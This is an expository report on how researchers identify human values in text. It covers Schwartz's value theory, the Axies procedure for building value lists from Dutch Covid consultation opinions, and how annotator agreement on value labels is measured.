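# Identifying human values in written text, by people and by machine

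## What a value is, and how it shows in a text

Identifying values in text means working out from a person's writing which broad goals they care about. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists do this with survey answers, news articles, party manifestos and social media posts, partly by reading and partly by machine. The work is harder because people seldom name their values. In spring 2020, a team at Delft University of Technology asked the Dutch public which Covid-19 measures the government should lift. One citizen wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again because "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." The answer doesn't mention a value by name, but Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues quote it in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* as an example of value-laden text, meaning text that shows, openly or by implication, that its writer cares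 about some value.

### From the sentence to the value

The citizen mentions a state, loneliness, and makes the factual claim that it kills more people than the virus does. *Reopening the doors of Dutch nursing homes during the COVID-19 crisis*, a monitoring study, partly supports this claim. It cites research in which loneliness and social isolation are independent risk factors for death from any cause, and mentions anecdotes from care staff about residents who died from a lack of visits. This evidence does not establish whether loneliness kills more people than the virus. But the answer hardly matters to the question of values, because somebody can believe the whole claim and still want the homes shut, say to protect the staff, while somebody else can think it exaggerated and want them open.

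Besides the words themselves, the reader also knows that this citizen picked visits to nursing homes from eight possible relaxations. But loneliness is a state and letting visitors in is a policy, and even together they don't name a value. The reader has to infer what the writer must care about for loneliness to count as a reason for letting visitors in.

The citizen's words could express any of four values. Taken literally, they call for the policy that leaves fewer people dead, which is a concern for safety. If "killer" is a manner of speaking and the citizen thinks loneliness is bad in itself, the value is mental health. If the citizen feels for the old in particular, and would not have written the same about lonely students, care for the vulnerable is the better name. If the citizen believes that residents should decide for themselves whom they see, and the deaths are only an extra argument,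 the value is freedom. The wording supports this last reading least, though nothing rules it out, and one person may well hold all four values at once.

Other participants in the same consultation stated some of these reasons. For *Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021), annotators (people who read and label texts) counted the arguments in 600 participants' answers. In favour of nursing-home visits, 77 people wrote that the risk of infection does not outweigh the risk of loneliness or of dying alone, 73 that residents badly need visitors and contact, and 17 that deciding about family visits is a fundamental right. Another 13 mentioned the distress of relatives, and 12 the help that visitors give to staff. All these people argued for the same policy, so anyone who inferred values from the policy alone would treat them as one group.

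The citizen's answer expresses the value *mental health*, although its most visible word is "loneliness". Loneliness is not a value, because nobody in this debate was striving for it. In the value list that Liscio and colleagues report for the Covid debate (a later section describes how annotators built it), "loneliness" is a keyword for mental health, alongside "quality of life" and "stress". For each value, the annotators also wrote a defining goal to explain what holding that value means in this context. For mental health, the goal is to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being. The citizen reports loneliness as harm to that well-being, and the keyword helps a reader find the goal.

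The answer also does not show that its writer was lonely, and detecting lonely writers is a different task from detecting writers' values. Of the participants who recommended opening the nursing homes, 71% expected no effect on their own lives, so many were presumably writing about other people's loneliness.

### What counts as a value

In this report, a value is a broad goal that a person considers important and that guides their choices and judgements. Examples are safety, personal freedom and respect for tradition. The definition follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is the most widely cited in the field. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs tied to feelings, as desirable goals that motivate action, and as standards by which people judge policies, events and one another. Values apply across situations, and each person ranks them by importance. Trade-offs between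 competing values shape what a person does more than any single value does.

This is enough to distinguish values from five other things in texts that people and machines easily mistake for them.

- **Topic.** "The council will discuss nursing homes on Tuesday." A reader learns what the text is about and nothing about what the writer wants.
- **Sentiment.** "The new visiting rules are awful." The writer dislikes the rules, but may find them too strict or too lax, and those two complaints rest on different values.
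- **Emotion.** "I cried all the way home." Schwartz holds that values become infused with feeling once something activates them, so tears are a fair sign that some value is at stake. They do not identify it.
- **State.** "My father has had no company since March." This is a condition somebody is in. A state can be mild or severe, but it makes no sense to ask whether a person ranks having no company above or below freedom. One can ask it about well-being.
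- **Rule of conduct.** "Visitors must wear a mask." A rule covers a particular act in a particular setting. One visitor obeys it for the sake of safety and another because he dislikes breaking rules.

Of the five, a state probably misleads most often, because it is so close to being informative. It becomes evidence of a value when the writer presents it as the success or failure of something worth having. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into its labels. Experts marked the values in 2,648 news articles and manifesto excerpts in nine languages, and recorded whether the text presents each value as attained or constrained. Under that scheme, the Dutch citizen expresses mental health, if that is the right value, as constrained. This is different from the text's stance, which is whether it supports or opposes the value. A person who complains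 that a value is under threat normally supports it.

A text can also state some values openly and leave others implicit. Liscio and colleagues give the example of an online post about a protest against Covid measures, in which the writer mentions freedom explicitly but only implies a concern for health. Schwartz argues that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. Writers may therefore leave a value unstated because they have not noticed it, rather than because they are hiding it or taking it for granted.

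Because of this, researchers who label texts usually speak of the value a text *expresses* and leave open for the moment what its writer holds. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) defines value expression as the extent to which a post expresses attributes associated with a value. One of its examples is a post saying that not every disability is visible. All the annotators found in it a strong concern for the equality and protection of all people, and none found tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be modest in judging strangers, while others saw little humility in it.

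### Schwartz's ten values and the circle

Labelling texts consistently requires a fixed list of values. Researchers most often use Schwartz's. He looked for values that people in every society recognise, and reasoned that they should reflect needs that every society has: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. He arrived at ten values, which he and his co-workers divided into 19 in 2012. The table gives both versions, following the order of the ten values around a circle, so the last row adjoins the first.

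| Value | Defining goal | Parts in the version with 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Undivided |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image) |
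| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break social norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

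The core of the theory is the circle, which rests on the principle that pursuing one value also helps some values and harms others. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, give the example of defying authority. Defiance serves both self-direction and stimulation, so these two are neighbours on the circle. It also violates conformity, which therefore lies across from them. More broadly, openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposed to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposed to self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz points out that people do pursue competing values, but at different times and in different settings rather than in a single act.

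The theory also places values that concern outcomes for oneself on one side of the circle, and values that concern outcomes for others or for institutions on the other. It distinguishes values that protect against anxiety and threat, such as security and power, from goals that people pursue when they feel free of them, such as universalism and self-direction.

Schwartz compares the circle of values to the continuum of colours, where the line between blue and green is partly a matter of convenience. He wrote in 1992 that his own partition was arbitrary and that a better one might replace it. The later version, with 19 values, is an improvement in some places. For example, a study in Italy, Spain and Germany separated the two parts of security and found that concern for a stable society strongly predicted a belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did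 not. To test the finer division, Schwartz and colleagues gave a questionnaire with three items per value to 6,059 people in ten countries. The results supported 19 distinct values in largely the predicted order, but these were convenience samples, and nearly two thirds of the participants were students. The team had also found little sign of a separate dependability value when they reviewed earlier data, but kept it on conceptual grounds.

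The circle summarises how people's ratings of values go together on questionnaires. Neighbouring values need not appear in the same sentences of a text, and opposite values sometimes do. A person arguing about a lockdown, for example, will often mention freedom and safety together. The lack of sharp boundaries between values does carry over to texts. If motives shade into one another, some texts will lie on the border between two labels, however carefully someone defines them.

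Suppose a reader decides that the nursing-home answer expresses care for the residents. Under Schwartz's scheme, that is benevolence if the writer has people close to him in mind, and universalism if he means old people in general. The citizen did not say whether he had a mother in a home. If the reader chooses mental health instead, there is no such value among Schwartz's ten or 19. Security is the obvious substitute, but a doubtful one. When Schwartz and colleagues mapped the answers from 255 samples, the questionnaire item on health lay far from the security items in 45% of them. They concluded that health may be a value of its own whose meaning varies across cultures. Schwartz's values are general, meant to apply in every area of life, while mental health, as Liscio and colleagues use it, is a context-specific value, which annotators defined for one subject of decision. Values on one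 kind of list need not match those on the other.

### Moral foundations theory

The other common scheme is moral foundations theory, by the psychologist Jesse Graham and colleagues. It has five foundations, each running from a virtue to a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, 2024) recounts the founders' comparison with taste, in which five innate foundations combine to produce a moral judgement as five kinds of receptor combine to produce every flavour. The theory is narrower than Schwartz's because it deals with moral intuitions, which typically arise when somebody perceives a wrong, whereas Schwartz's list also includes non-moral goals such as pleasure or success. The nursing-home answer fits easily under care and harm, but a second answer from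 the Dutch consultation, "Someone's got to keep the economy going," fits no evident foundation. Scharfbillig and colleagues add that hundreds of samples in over 80 countries support Schwartz's theory, while the evidence that the moral foundations hold across cultures is more mixed. They were explaining their own choice of Schwartz, but the breadth of the samples is still a good reason to favour it. They do consider the foundations well suited to moralised language, which is common on social media.

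### Choices with reasons attached

The Dutch answers come from a participatory value evaluation, a kind of survey that puts citizens in the position of a policymaker with limited means. Participants see the options the government is considering, the estimated effects of each, and a limit they may not exceed. They then choose a package of options and explain their choice in writing.

In the Covid consultation, which Mouter and colleagues ran from 29 April to 4 May 2020, the limit was on added pressure on the health-care system. The eight options ranged from nursing-home visits to reopening bars and restaurants, and each would increase that pressure by some percentage. No package could add more than 50%, and the researchers told participants that anything above 25% would overstretch the system. Participants also saw figures for each option's effects: extra deaths below and above the age of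 70, lasting physical injuries, lasting mental injuries avoided, and households spared a long-term loss of income. The researchers varied these figures between participants to estimate how much each effect influenced people's choices. After submitting their advice, participants explained it in writing, then named the options the government should not consider and explained why. The consultation drew 3,358 members of a survey panel, chosen to match the population in age and gender, and 26,293 others who chose to join. Together they wrote more than 100,000 explanations.

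People's choices and the reasons they give can suggest different values, as they did in the consultation. When Mouter and colleagues modelled the choices, the number of mental injuries avoided had no detectable influence on which options people picked. But loneliness was the reason people gave most often for opening the nursing homes, and 59 of the 600 participants supported reopening businesses for the sake of well-being and mental health. The choices alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the Dutch did not care about mental health. Participants probably had their own idea of what isolation does to people and paid little attention to the figure on the screen. Their concern would then appear in the model as part of a general liking for the option, and the reasons for that liking cannot be identified from the choices.

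Participants wrote their reasons after choosing, so if Schwartz is right that values mostly work outside awareness, some of those reasons may be justifications they came up with afterwards. The cap on the total partly counters this, because choosing one option often means giving up another, and in Schwartz's account such conflicts bring values to mind.

### Three tasks

Working out what people value from such material involves three tasks, which Liscio calls identification, classification and preference estimation. Identification means finding out which values matter in the context and listing them. Classification, or value detection, means deciding which of the listed values a given text expresses. Preference estimation means estimating a particular person's value priority, which is which of those values they put first in the decision.

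For the nursing-home answer, mental health is on the list of values only because of the first task. Detection means deciding that a sentence about loneliness and death expresses that value, and perhaps safety or care as well. Estimating the citizen's priorities is a separate task. Someone who asks for visitors during a pandemic may rank residents' well-being above their protection from infection, or may believe, as this citizen's words suggest, that the visits would prevent more deaths than they cause. A ranking found here also would not hold in every situation. Liscio notes that a person may generally prefer freedom to safety but reverse the order during a pandemic. Mistakes in one task also affect the next. If mental health is missing from the list, an annotator has to file the answer under security or benevolence, and whoever then estimates the citizen's priorities will be weighing a value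 the citizen may never have had in mind.

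## Choosing the list of values to look for

Annotators can only find values that are on their list. Schwartz's list, for example, does not include mental health. The list therefore has to be chosen first, and the choice is mostly between a general list such as Schwartz's and a context-specific one.

### General lists and lists made for one subject

A general list of values lets researchers compare debates. If one team labels the Covid answers with Schwartz's values and another team uses them on a debate about wind turbines, anybody can check which debate shows more concern for security. With a separate list for each debate, somebody would first have to decide which energy value corresponds to which Covid value. A general list also has definitions that researchers have refined over many years, and it helps to explain broad attitudes. Liscio and colleagues give political activism and openness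 to immigration as examples of such attitudes.

General lists of values are less useful for narrow decisions. A municipality planning its switch to green energy could ask residents whether they put security before self-direction, or whether they put an unspoilt landscape before independence from outside energy suppliers. Liscio and colleagues conjecture that laypeople would find the second question easier and that policymakers would learn more from the answers. They also argue that a value's meaning can depend on the subject. Privacy can mean being left alone or having control over who collects and shares information about oneself. The second meaning is the relevant one on social media, and a definition broad enough to cover both gives annotators less guidance.

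A list of values drawn from people's writing need not be limited to one subject. Liscio and colleagues cite work by Ryan Boyd and co-workers, who drew values from free text such as Facebook status updates and found that these covered people's real-world behaviour better than values from Schwartz's questionnaire. In a follow-up, Steven Wilson and co-workers had crowd workers, people paid for small online tasks, arrange such values in a hierarchy. Both teams were looking for general values. A researcher who dislikes Schwartz's list because it is far from everyday language can therefore either build a general list from ordinary writing or make one for the debate at hand.

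### A finer general list

Researchers can also keep Schwartz's framework but divide it more finely. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) proposes a taxonomy of 54 values on several levels. The lowest level lists concrete aims, such as having freedom of thought or being broadminded. The next level groups them into 20 categories: Schwartz's 19 narrower values, plus objectivity, which is placed under universalism. An annotator can ask whether an argument appeals to freedom of thought, which is easier to picture than self-direction, and the researcher can still report results for the broader category.

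The extra detail makes values harder for machines to identify. Kiesel and colleagues had annotators label 5,270 arguments from four cultures and then trained machines on the labels. The machines' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a machine misses labels or adds wrong ones, reached 0.81 at best but averaged 0.25, so the machines did badly on many of the values. This may be partly because a finer list leaves fewer examples of each value to learn from.

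Long lists can also cause trouble for language models that work from instructions alone. The obvious method is to paste all the definitions into the prompt and ask which values a text expresses. *EAVIT* (2025) warns that language models tend to get worse at complex tasks as the prompt grows, and suggests asking about one value at a time, which takes 54 questions per text instead of one. The warning relies on a 2023 finding about prompts of two to four thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), so it may matter much less for current models.

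A list of 54 values still has to cover every debate, and most of those values will be irrelevant to any given debate.

### How Axies builds a list from opinions

In *Axies* (Greek for "values"), Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) describe a procedure for making a context-specific list. The values that matter in a lockdown are hard to think up in the abstract, so a small group of people read one opinion at a time and ask what its writer cares about, first separately and then together. Software chooses which opinions they read, because there are too many for people to read them all. The team had 59,461 opinions from the Covid consultation and 3,221 from a similar consultation on energy policy in the Frisian municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân.

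The software begins by turning every opinion into a vector, here a row of 768 numbers. It does this with Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. A value gets a vector as well. If the value's name is n and its keywords are k₁ to kₘ, its vector is

M(v) = [M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)] / ‖M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)‖

where M(x) is the vector that the model gives to x, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The value thus points in the average direction of its name and keywords, and the division gives all values the same length, whether they have three keywords or thirty. To compare an opinion with a value, or with another opinion, the software uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Two vectors that point the same way have distance 0.

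Each unread opinion has a score, d. This is its distance to the nearest thing already covered, meaning any opinion that somebody in the group has seen or any value that the annotator in question has written down. The software always shows the opinion with the highest d, a rule known as farthest-first traversal. At the start every d is infinite, so the first opinion is a random one. The annotator reads it, adds or edits values, and the software updates the score of every remaining opinion o:

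new d(o) = the smallest of: old d(o); the distance from o to the opinion just shown; the distances from o to any values just added

The opinions and distances below are invented to show one step. The annotator has already read an opinion about lonely parents and written down a value for it. Four opinions remain.

| Unread opinion | d before | Distance to the opinion shown | Distance to the new value | d after |
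|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small shops are going bankrupt." | 0.70 | (shown) | | |
| "Help every business, not only the airlines." | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Let the children play football again." | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| "My grandmother sits alone all day." | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The software shows the opinion about shops because it has the highest score, 0.70. The annotator adds the value *economic security*. The opinion about airlines had the second-highest score, 0.60, but it is close to the new value, so its score falls to 0.30. The opinion about football stays at 0.55 and comes next. The opinion about the grandmother comes later because the annotator has already dealt with loneliness.

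This rule favours variety over frequency. Annotators may see an argument that thousands of people made only once or twice, about as often as an eccentric one. That suits the purpose of finding all the values, but what the annotators read can't be used to estimate how common each value is. The rule also depends on how the language model, Sentence-BERT, measures similarity. If it put "loneliness kills" close to "corona kills" because of the shared verb, an annotator who had read one might never see the other.

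When an annotator adds a value, the software suggests five related words as keywords. It takes them from a set of word vectors that another team had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Without that adjustment, the software could easily suggest "restriction" for "freedom", since the two words appear in similar sentences.

Annotators decide for themselves when to stop, but they are advised to continue until several new opinions in a row have changed nothing on the list, which qualitative researchers call saturation. To help them judge, a chart shows a bar for each opinion read. The bar's colour shows what the annotator did with the opinion, and its length shows the score at which the software fetched it. Annotators can also ask for unread opinions close to a value whose wording they are unhappy with.

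Then the group merges its lists. The software pools all the values and shows the most similar pair first, again comparing them by their vectors. Whoever wrote each value explains it to the others, with the original opinions on screen if necessary. The group can merge the two values, reword one or both to make the difference clearer, or leave them unchanged, in which case the software does not show the pair again. Starting with the most similar pairs saves time because each merger removes a value that the group would otherwise have to compare with the rest. Finally, the annotators check each value against Schwartz's features of a value, except the one about applying across situations, and write its defining goal.

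Six people tried the procedure, in two groups of three. For the Covid debate, each person read for a little over an hour and listed between 8 and 14 values. The first group then merged its 35 values into 11, and the second merged its 32 into 9, each in just under two hours. Each final list therefore took between eight and ten person-hours. That is a modest amount of work, but even at ten seconds per opinion, an annotator can read only about 400 of the 59,461 opinions in a little over an hour.

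### Two groups, two places for loneliness

Both groups read from the same corpus with the same software but treated loneliness differently. According to the full lists in the appendix to Liscio's dissertation, the first group made it a keyword of *well-being*, defined as being content and without worries. They put "social isolation" under a separate value, *being social*, which covered contact with friends, neighbours and acquaintances. The 2022 paper's overview of the lists omits *being social*, though the crowd workers did use it. The second group put loneliness under *mental health*, together with "living alone" and a keyword about visiting ill people in a nursing home. Their closest value to *being social* was *belonging to a group*, with keywords such as "miss friends", "grandparent" and "cuddling".

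The citizen's comment that loneliness is a bigger killer than the virus is fairly easy to label with the second group's list, but harder with the first group's. An annotator using the first list could defend *well-being*, *being social*, *care* (making sure that somebody looks after everyone) or *nuclear family* (being together with parents, children and siblings). A policymaker reading the results would conclude from the second list that citizens worry about mental health, and from the first perhaps that they miss their families.

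The 2022 paper nevertheless concludes that Axies gives consistent lists whoever applies it. To test this, Liscio and colleagues had crowd workers label 100 opinions with both lists, three workers per opinion, and counted a label only if at least two workers had chosen it. For each pair of values, one from each list, they then calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of opinions with both labels divided by the number with at least one. Every value in one list had a similarity above zero with some value in the other.

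That is a weak test. If two values each went to 20 of the 100 opinions at random, they would share four opinions on average, for a similarity of about 0.11. A score above zero is therefore close to what chance would give, especially when each value has nine or more possible matches. The authors say that they could not test this result statistically and that it needs a better experiment. The names and defining goals are better evidence. Both groups found an economic value, a safety value, autonomy, equal treatment and enjoyment, so a third group would probably find these too. The groups differed in how they divided up the values related to loneliness, family and company, which matter most for nursing homes.

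### Whether a list made for the debate is easier to use

Liscio and colleagues compared their lists with Schwartz's ten values in several ways. To judge usefulness to policy, they used two raters whom they call policy experts, both graduate students in technology and policy who knew both consultations. The raters saw all 57 values in random order, without knowing which list each came from. They rated how much knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help a policymaker, once for Covid and once for energy. In each debate, the values listed for that debate scored well above Schwartz's. For energy, Schwartz's values did no better than those from the Covid lists. Liscio and colleagues suggest that general values were more useful in the pandemic because it affected so many parts of life.

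Individual scores deserve some caution because they come from only two raters. The first group's value *control* is defined by the goal of respecting rules so that the disease does not spread, yet it scored below 3 out of 5 for Covid and above 3 for energy policy. The raters may have reacted to the name and ignored the definition.

The other tests used 72 crowd workers, kept from an original 115 after attention checks. Schwartz's list scored highest on clarity, averaging 4.58 out of 5. The Covid lists followed at 4.47 and 4.34, too close to count as a real difference, and the energy lists got 4.29 and 3.95. The least clear value, from an energy list, was *distrust*, which stands for the view that governments and large companies should not solve problems for citizens.

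Workers also rated how easily they could tell two values apart, and neither kind of list did better overall. Within Schwartz's list, Conformity and Tradition scored 1.67 out of 5, while Conformity and Self-direction scored 5, which fits their places on Schwartz's circle. But only three people rated each pair, and one of the attention checks favoured people who see opposite values as distinct, because it removed workers who scored the opposites Tradition and Self-direction below 3. The low score for Conformity and Tradition is more informative, since none of the checks favoured workers who gave it.

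Crowd workers labelled 100 opinions from each debate, and they used the context-specific values more often than Schwartz's. On the Covid opinions, the labels added up to 238 with the first group's list, 172 with the second's and 113 with Schwartz's. For energy the totals were 149, 183 and 90. The paper takes this as a sign that people recognise the context-specific values more easily. Some of the difference comes from the length of the lists, though. The first energy list has 14 values and averaged 10.6 labels per value, hardly more than the 9.0 for Schwartz's list. More labels also need not mean better ones, since people can apply a vague value to many different opinions.

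Agreement between annotators is the better test. The table shows the kappa for each value in the Covid debate, taken from the appendix to Liscio's dissertation. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The next section explains how to calculate it.

| First group's list | Second group's list | Schwartz's list |
|---|---|---|
| Economic prosperity 0.53 | Economic security 0.63 | Benevolence 0.18 |
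| Nuclear family 0.27 | Mental health 0.51 | Universalism 0.09 |
| Being social 0.22 | Acceptance of misbehaviour 0.39 | Security 0.08 |
| Well-being 0.15 | Safety and health 0.23 | Tradition 0.08 |
| Fairness 0.14 | Pleasure 0.22 | Hedonism 0.07 |
| Care 0.10 | Belonging to a group 0.16 | Self-direction 0.06 |
| Enjoyment 0.10 | Equality 0.08 | Stimulation 0.06 |
| Safety 0.08 | Autonomy 0.01 | Power 0.04 |
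| Feasibility −0.06 | Conformity −0.02 | Achievement 0.00 |
| Autonomy −0.07 | | Conformity −0.06 |
| Control −0.08 | | |

The simple average of these figures is 0.18 for the two new lists together and 0.06 for Schwartz's. For energy, the averages are 0.19 and just under 0.10. The differences are statistically significant in both debates, which gives some support to the claim that people apply context-specific lists more consistently. But 0.18 is still poor agreement, and for about half of the new Covid values the workers did little better than chance.

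A few values also account for much of the advantage. Without *economic prosperity*, the first group's average drops from 0.13 to below 0.09, not far from Schwartz's 0.06. The second group's list is more robust and still averages 0.20 without *economic security*. In the energy debate, the highest figure, 0.63, is for *landscape preservation*.

These values have an obvious vocabulary. Opinions that mention bankruptcy get the economic label, opinions that mention windmills spoiling the view get the landscape label, and three strangers will mostly agree. But they may be agreeing about the topic rather than the value, since somebody can mention bankruptcies while arguing that lives matter more than shops. The third-highest value on the second list, *acceptance of misbehaviour*, is defined as the goal of accepting that people might not follow the measures. Its keywords include "People are already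 doing it" and "We see it every day", which are arguments for lifting a rule that nobody obeys. It is doubtful that anyone pursues such acceptance as a goal, so by this report's definition of a value it should probably not be on the list. The same goes for *inevitability* on an energy list. A list that stays very close to what people write can include their topics and arguments as well as their values.

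On the whole, redefining an abstract value for the pandemic did not make people agree on it. *Autonomy* scored −0.07 and 0.01 in the new lists, while Self-direction, the closest value in Schwartz's list, scored 0.06. *Conformity* was near zero in both kinds of list, and the first group's *safety* scored the same as Schwartz's Security. The clearest exception is *pleasure*, which scored 0.22 against 0.07 for Hedonism. The gain came mostly from adding concrete values that Schwartz's list does not have, and *mental health* is the best example. A researcher who needs a general list for comparison might therefore get much of the benefit by keeping that list and adding the two or three concrete concerns that dominate the debate. This is an inference from the scores, and the experiments did not test it.

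*Mental health* and Tradition also show that a clear definition doesn't guarantee agreement. Workers found Schwartz's definitions at least as clear as the others, and Tradition is a familiar idea, yet agreement on it was 0.08 in both debates. People can understand a value's definition and still disagree about whether a sentence about lockdowns or windmills relates to that value. Kappa is also unstable for values that workers assign only a few times.

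### How far to trust the comparison

The people who used Schwartz's list were different from those who used the new lists. The 2021 study had 52 crowd workers and no comparison with Schwartz. The 2022 paper keeps those 52 and adds 20 more, and exactly 20 of the 72 worked with Schwartz's values, ten on each debate. The Schwartz workers therefore seem to have joined later, as a separate batch. If they were less careful or less interested, their agreement would be lower for reasons unrelated to the list. With ten people per debate, a few careless ones could lower it noticeably.

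The lists depend on six annotators, all highly educated researchers or students working on values, aged between 20 and 35 and living in the Netherlands. They may have missed values that matter to older or less educated citizens, the very people whom the many opinions about nursing homes concern. Some annotators did not read Dutch fluently, so the team used machine translation. The keywords still show traces of it, such as "mouth caps", a literal translation of the Dutch word for face masks. Liscio and colleagues also point out that values drawn from residents' opinions may not suit health-care workers, who would count as a different context.

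It is also unclear what the software contributes. Nobody has compared Axies with the same procedure without the vectors and the farthest-first rule, and the Axies paper lists this as future work. Three people who read 400 random opinions each and then talked for two hours might arrive at much the same list. The software is most likely to help with rare values, which a random sample could easily miss. It probably made little difference for *mental health*, because so many participants wrote about loneliness.

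### Moving between the two kinds of list

It seems hard to get the benefits of both kinds of list by labelling with a context-specific one and translating the results into Schwartz's values afterwards. Crowd workers applied both kinds to the same 100 opinions, which allows a rough check, and most links between the context-specific values and Schwartz's were weak. In the energy debate, Self-direction and Universalism each corresponded to several context-specific values, as expected if those are narrower versions of Schwartz's. But Stimulation and Tradition corresponded to almost nothing in that debate, and the same was true of Achievement and Conformity in the Covid debate.

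The result for Conformity is odd, because the second group's Covid list has a value with the same name. Workers who used that list and workers who used Schwartz's apparently had different opinions in mind when they chose it. The second group's version is about complying with official guidelines, while Schwartz's is about restraint towards other people and social norms in general. But agreement was around zero in both cases, so noise alone could explain the mismatch. Either way, a shared name is a poor basis for translating labels from one list to the other. If a project needs both kinds of value, it is safer to label a sample of texts with both lists from the start.

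### Lists that language models propose

Liscio and colleagues argued in 2022 that naming a value and judging its relevance takes human intelligence, and they gave software only a supporting role. More recent work uses language models to name values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses an open-ended prompt to have a model extract values from conversations between people and language models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) builds an entire list. One model extracts what the paper calls perceptions from a large collection of texts, another names the values behind them, and the procedure then filters the names. Next, it measures how strongly various language models lean towards each value and works out the structure of the list from the correlations, much as Schwartz did with people's questionnaires.

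The texts in that study come from language models, and the aim is to describe the models' values, so the resulting list is no substitute for Schwartz's. But the first steps could also work on the 59,461 Dutch opinions, and a model could read all of them, whereas the annotators read perhaps one in a hundred. Filtering would be the hard part, because a model that names values freely will produce well-being, mental health, emotional health and quality of life, and these then have to be sorted into distinct values. The two human groups disagreed at this step, and different models or prompts may too. Researchers could use the crowd test unchanged on a model's list by giving three strangers the list and the same 100 opinions, then checking whether they agree more often than the crowd did on *well-being*.

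## Instructing annotators and measuring their agreement

Besides providing a list of values, researchers instruct annotators on how much text to read at a time, how many values they may choose, and what to do with a sentence that seems to contain none. Two teams that use the same list on the same texts but give different instructions can therefore end up with different labels and different amounts of disagreement.

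### How much text gets a label

Many researchers have annotators label single sentences. This shows where in a text a value appears, and one article yields many examples for training a machine. But the meaning of a sentence often depends on the text around it. On its own, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona" could come from someone who wants nursing homes open to visitors or from someone who wants money for a telephone helpline.

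Long sentences can also cause disagreement, because annotators may label different parts of them. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had students label evaluative language, meaning words that express feelings or assessments, in TED talks. In one sentence, a speaker said that biologists get "furious" and that there is "absolutely" no evidence yet for life beyond Earth. One student labelled only the first part and the other only the second, so they disagreed even though both had found evaluative language. The team suggests splitting such sentences into clauses.

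Kiesel and colleagues gave annotators whole arguments, each with a conclusion, a premise, and a note on whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. This tells the annotator what the writer is arguing for, but somebody has to extract the argument first. In the African editorials they used, the conclusions were mostly implicit, so the researchers had to compile them from several sentences. The annotators were therefore partly reading the researchers' wording.

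Labelling a whole post keeps all the context its writer supplied. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, labelled whole posts and comments from Reddit, a site divided into forums by subject. But a post that mentions safety once and freedom throughout may get both labels with equal weight, and the labels don't show which words prompted them.

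### One value, several, or a degree

If annotators must choose exactly one value, the results are easy to count and compare, but the annotators have to choose even when no single value stands out. Allowing several values avoids this, though a generous annotator may mark three where a strict one marks only the most obvious. The University of Helsinki's *Agree to Disagree* let annotators assign up to three values to a text, or write that it had none or that they needed more context. Agreement was poor on nearly every measure, and the best result was a kappa just above 0.2 for the Finnish texts. The format is not necessarily the cause, since each annotator also worked alone.

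A rating, say from 0 to 5, records how strongly a text expresses a value. It takes longer, and one person's 3 may be another's 4. Ranking texts against each other avoids this difference in how people use the scale. Borenstein and colleagues gave three annotators three posts at a time and asked which was most related to a given value. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.63, where 1 means the same order every time. That is fairly good, but the choice of posts probably made the ordering easier. The team had picked one post that a machine labelled with high confidence as expressing the value, one it labelled with low confidence and one it labelled with high confidence as the opposite. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the top post expresses the value.

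### Texts with no value, and values nobody states

Value-laden sentences are a minority in most kinds of text. Borenstein and colleagues considered it impractical to label random Reddit posts because so few would contain any of Schwartz's values. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a third of texts have identifiable value content. Without a "no value" option, annotators have to invent labels for the rest. Even with that option, the instructions can encourage them to do so. Kiesel and colleagues let annotators reject every value on the list, but told them that one to five values were typical. That is reasonable for arguments, since people usually argue for things they think are good, but it could lead annotators to find too many values in ordinary posts.

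The instructions must also specify whether implied values count. If only stated values count, annotators will probably agree more often but miss most of what people care about. Counting implied values lets an imaginative annotator connect almost any text to almost any value. As a compromise, Scharfbillig and colleagues told annotators to put the most directly expressed value first and to treat more distant interpretations as secondary. Imamovic and colleagues didn't specify whether implied values counted, and they list this among the causes of their low agreement. For example, the senior researcher and one student read the sentence "We have knowledge" as praise, while another student read it as a plain fact.

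### Presence and stance

The sentence "I never went to church" expresses tradition while going against it. An annotator who records only which values are present gives it the same label as "I never miss church". Borenstein and colleagues had this problem on a large scale. Their list of forums with the highest expression of tradition includes one for religion, one for questions to priests and one for atheism. They therefore trained a second model to detect stance, and had two annotators label 200 posts and comments as positive towards a value, negative towards it, or neutral or unrelated. The annotators' agreement was a kappa of 0.47, and they resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

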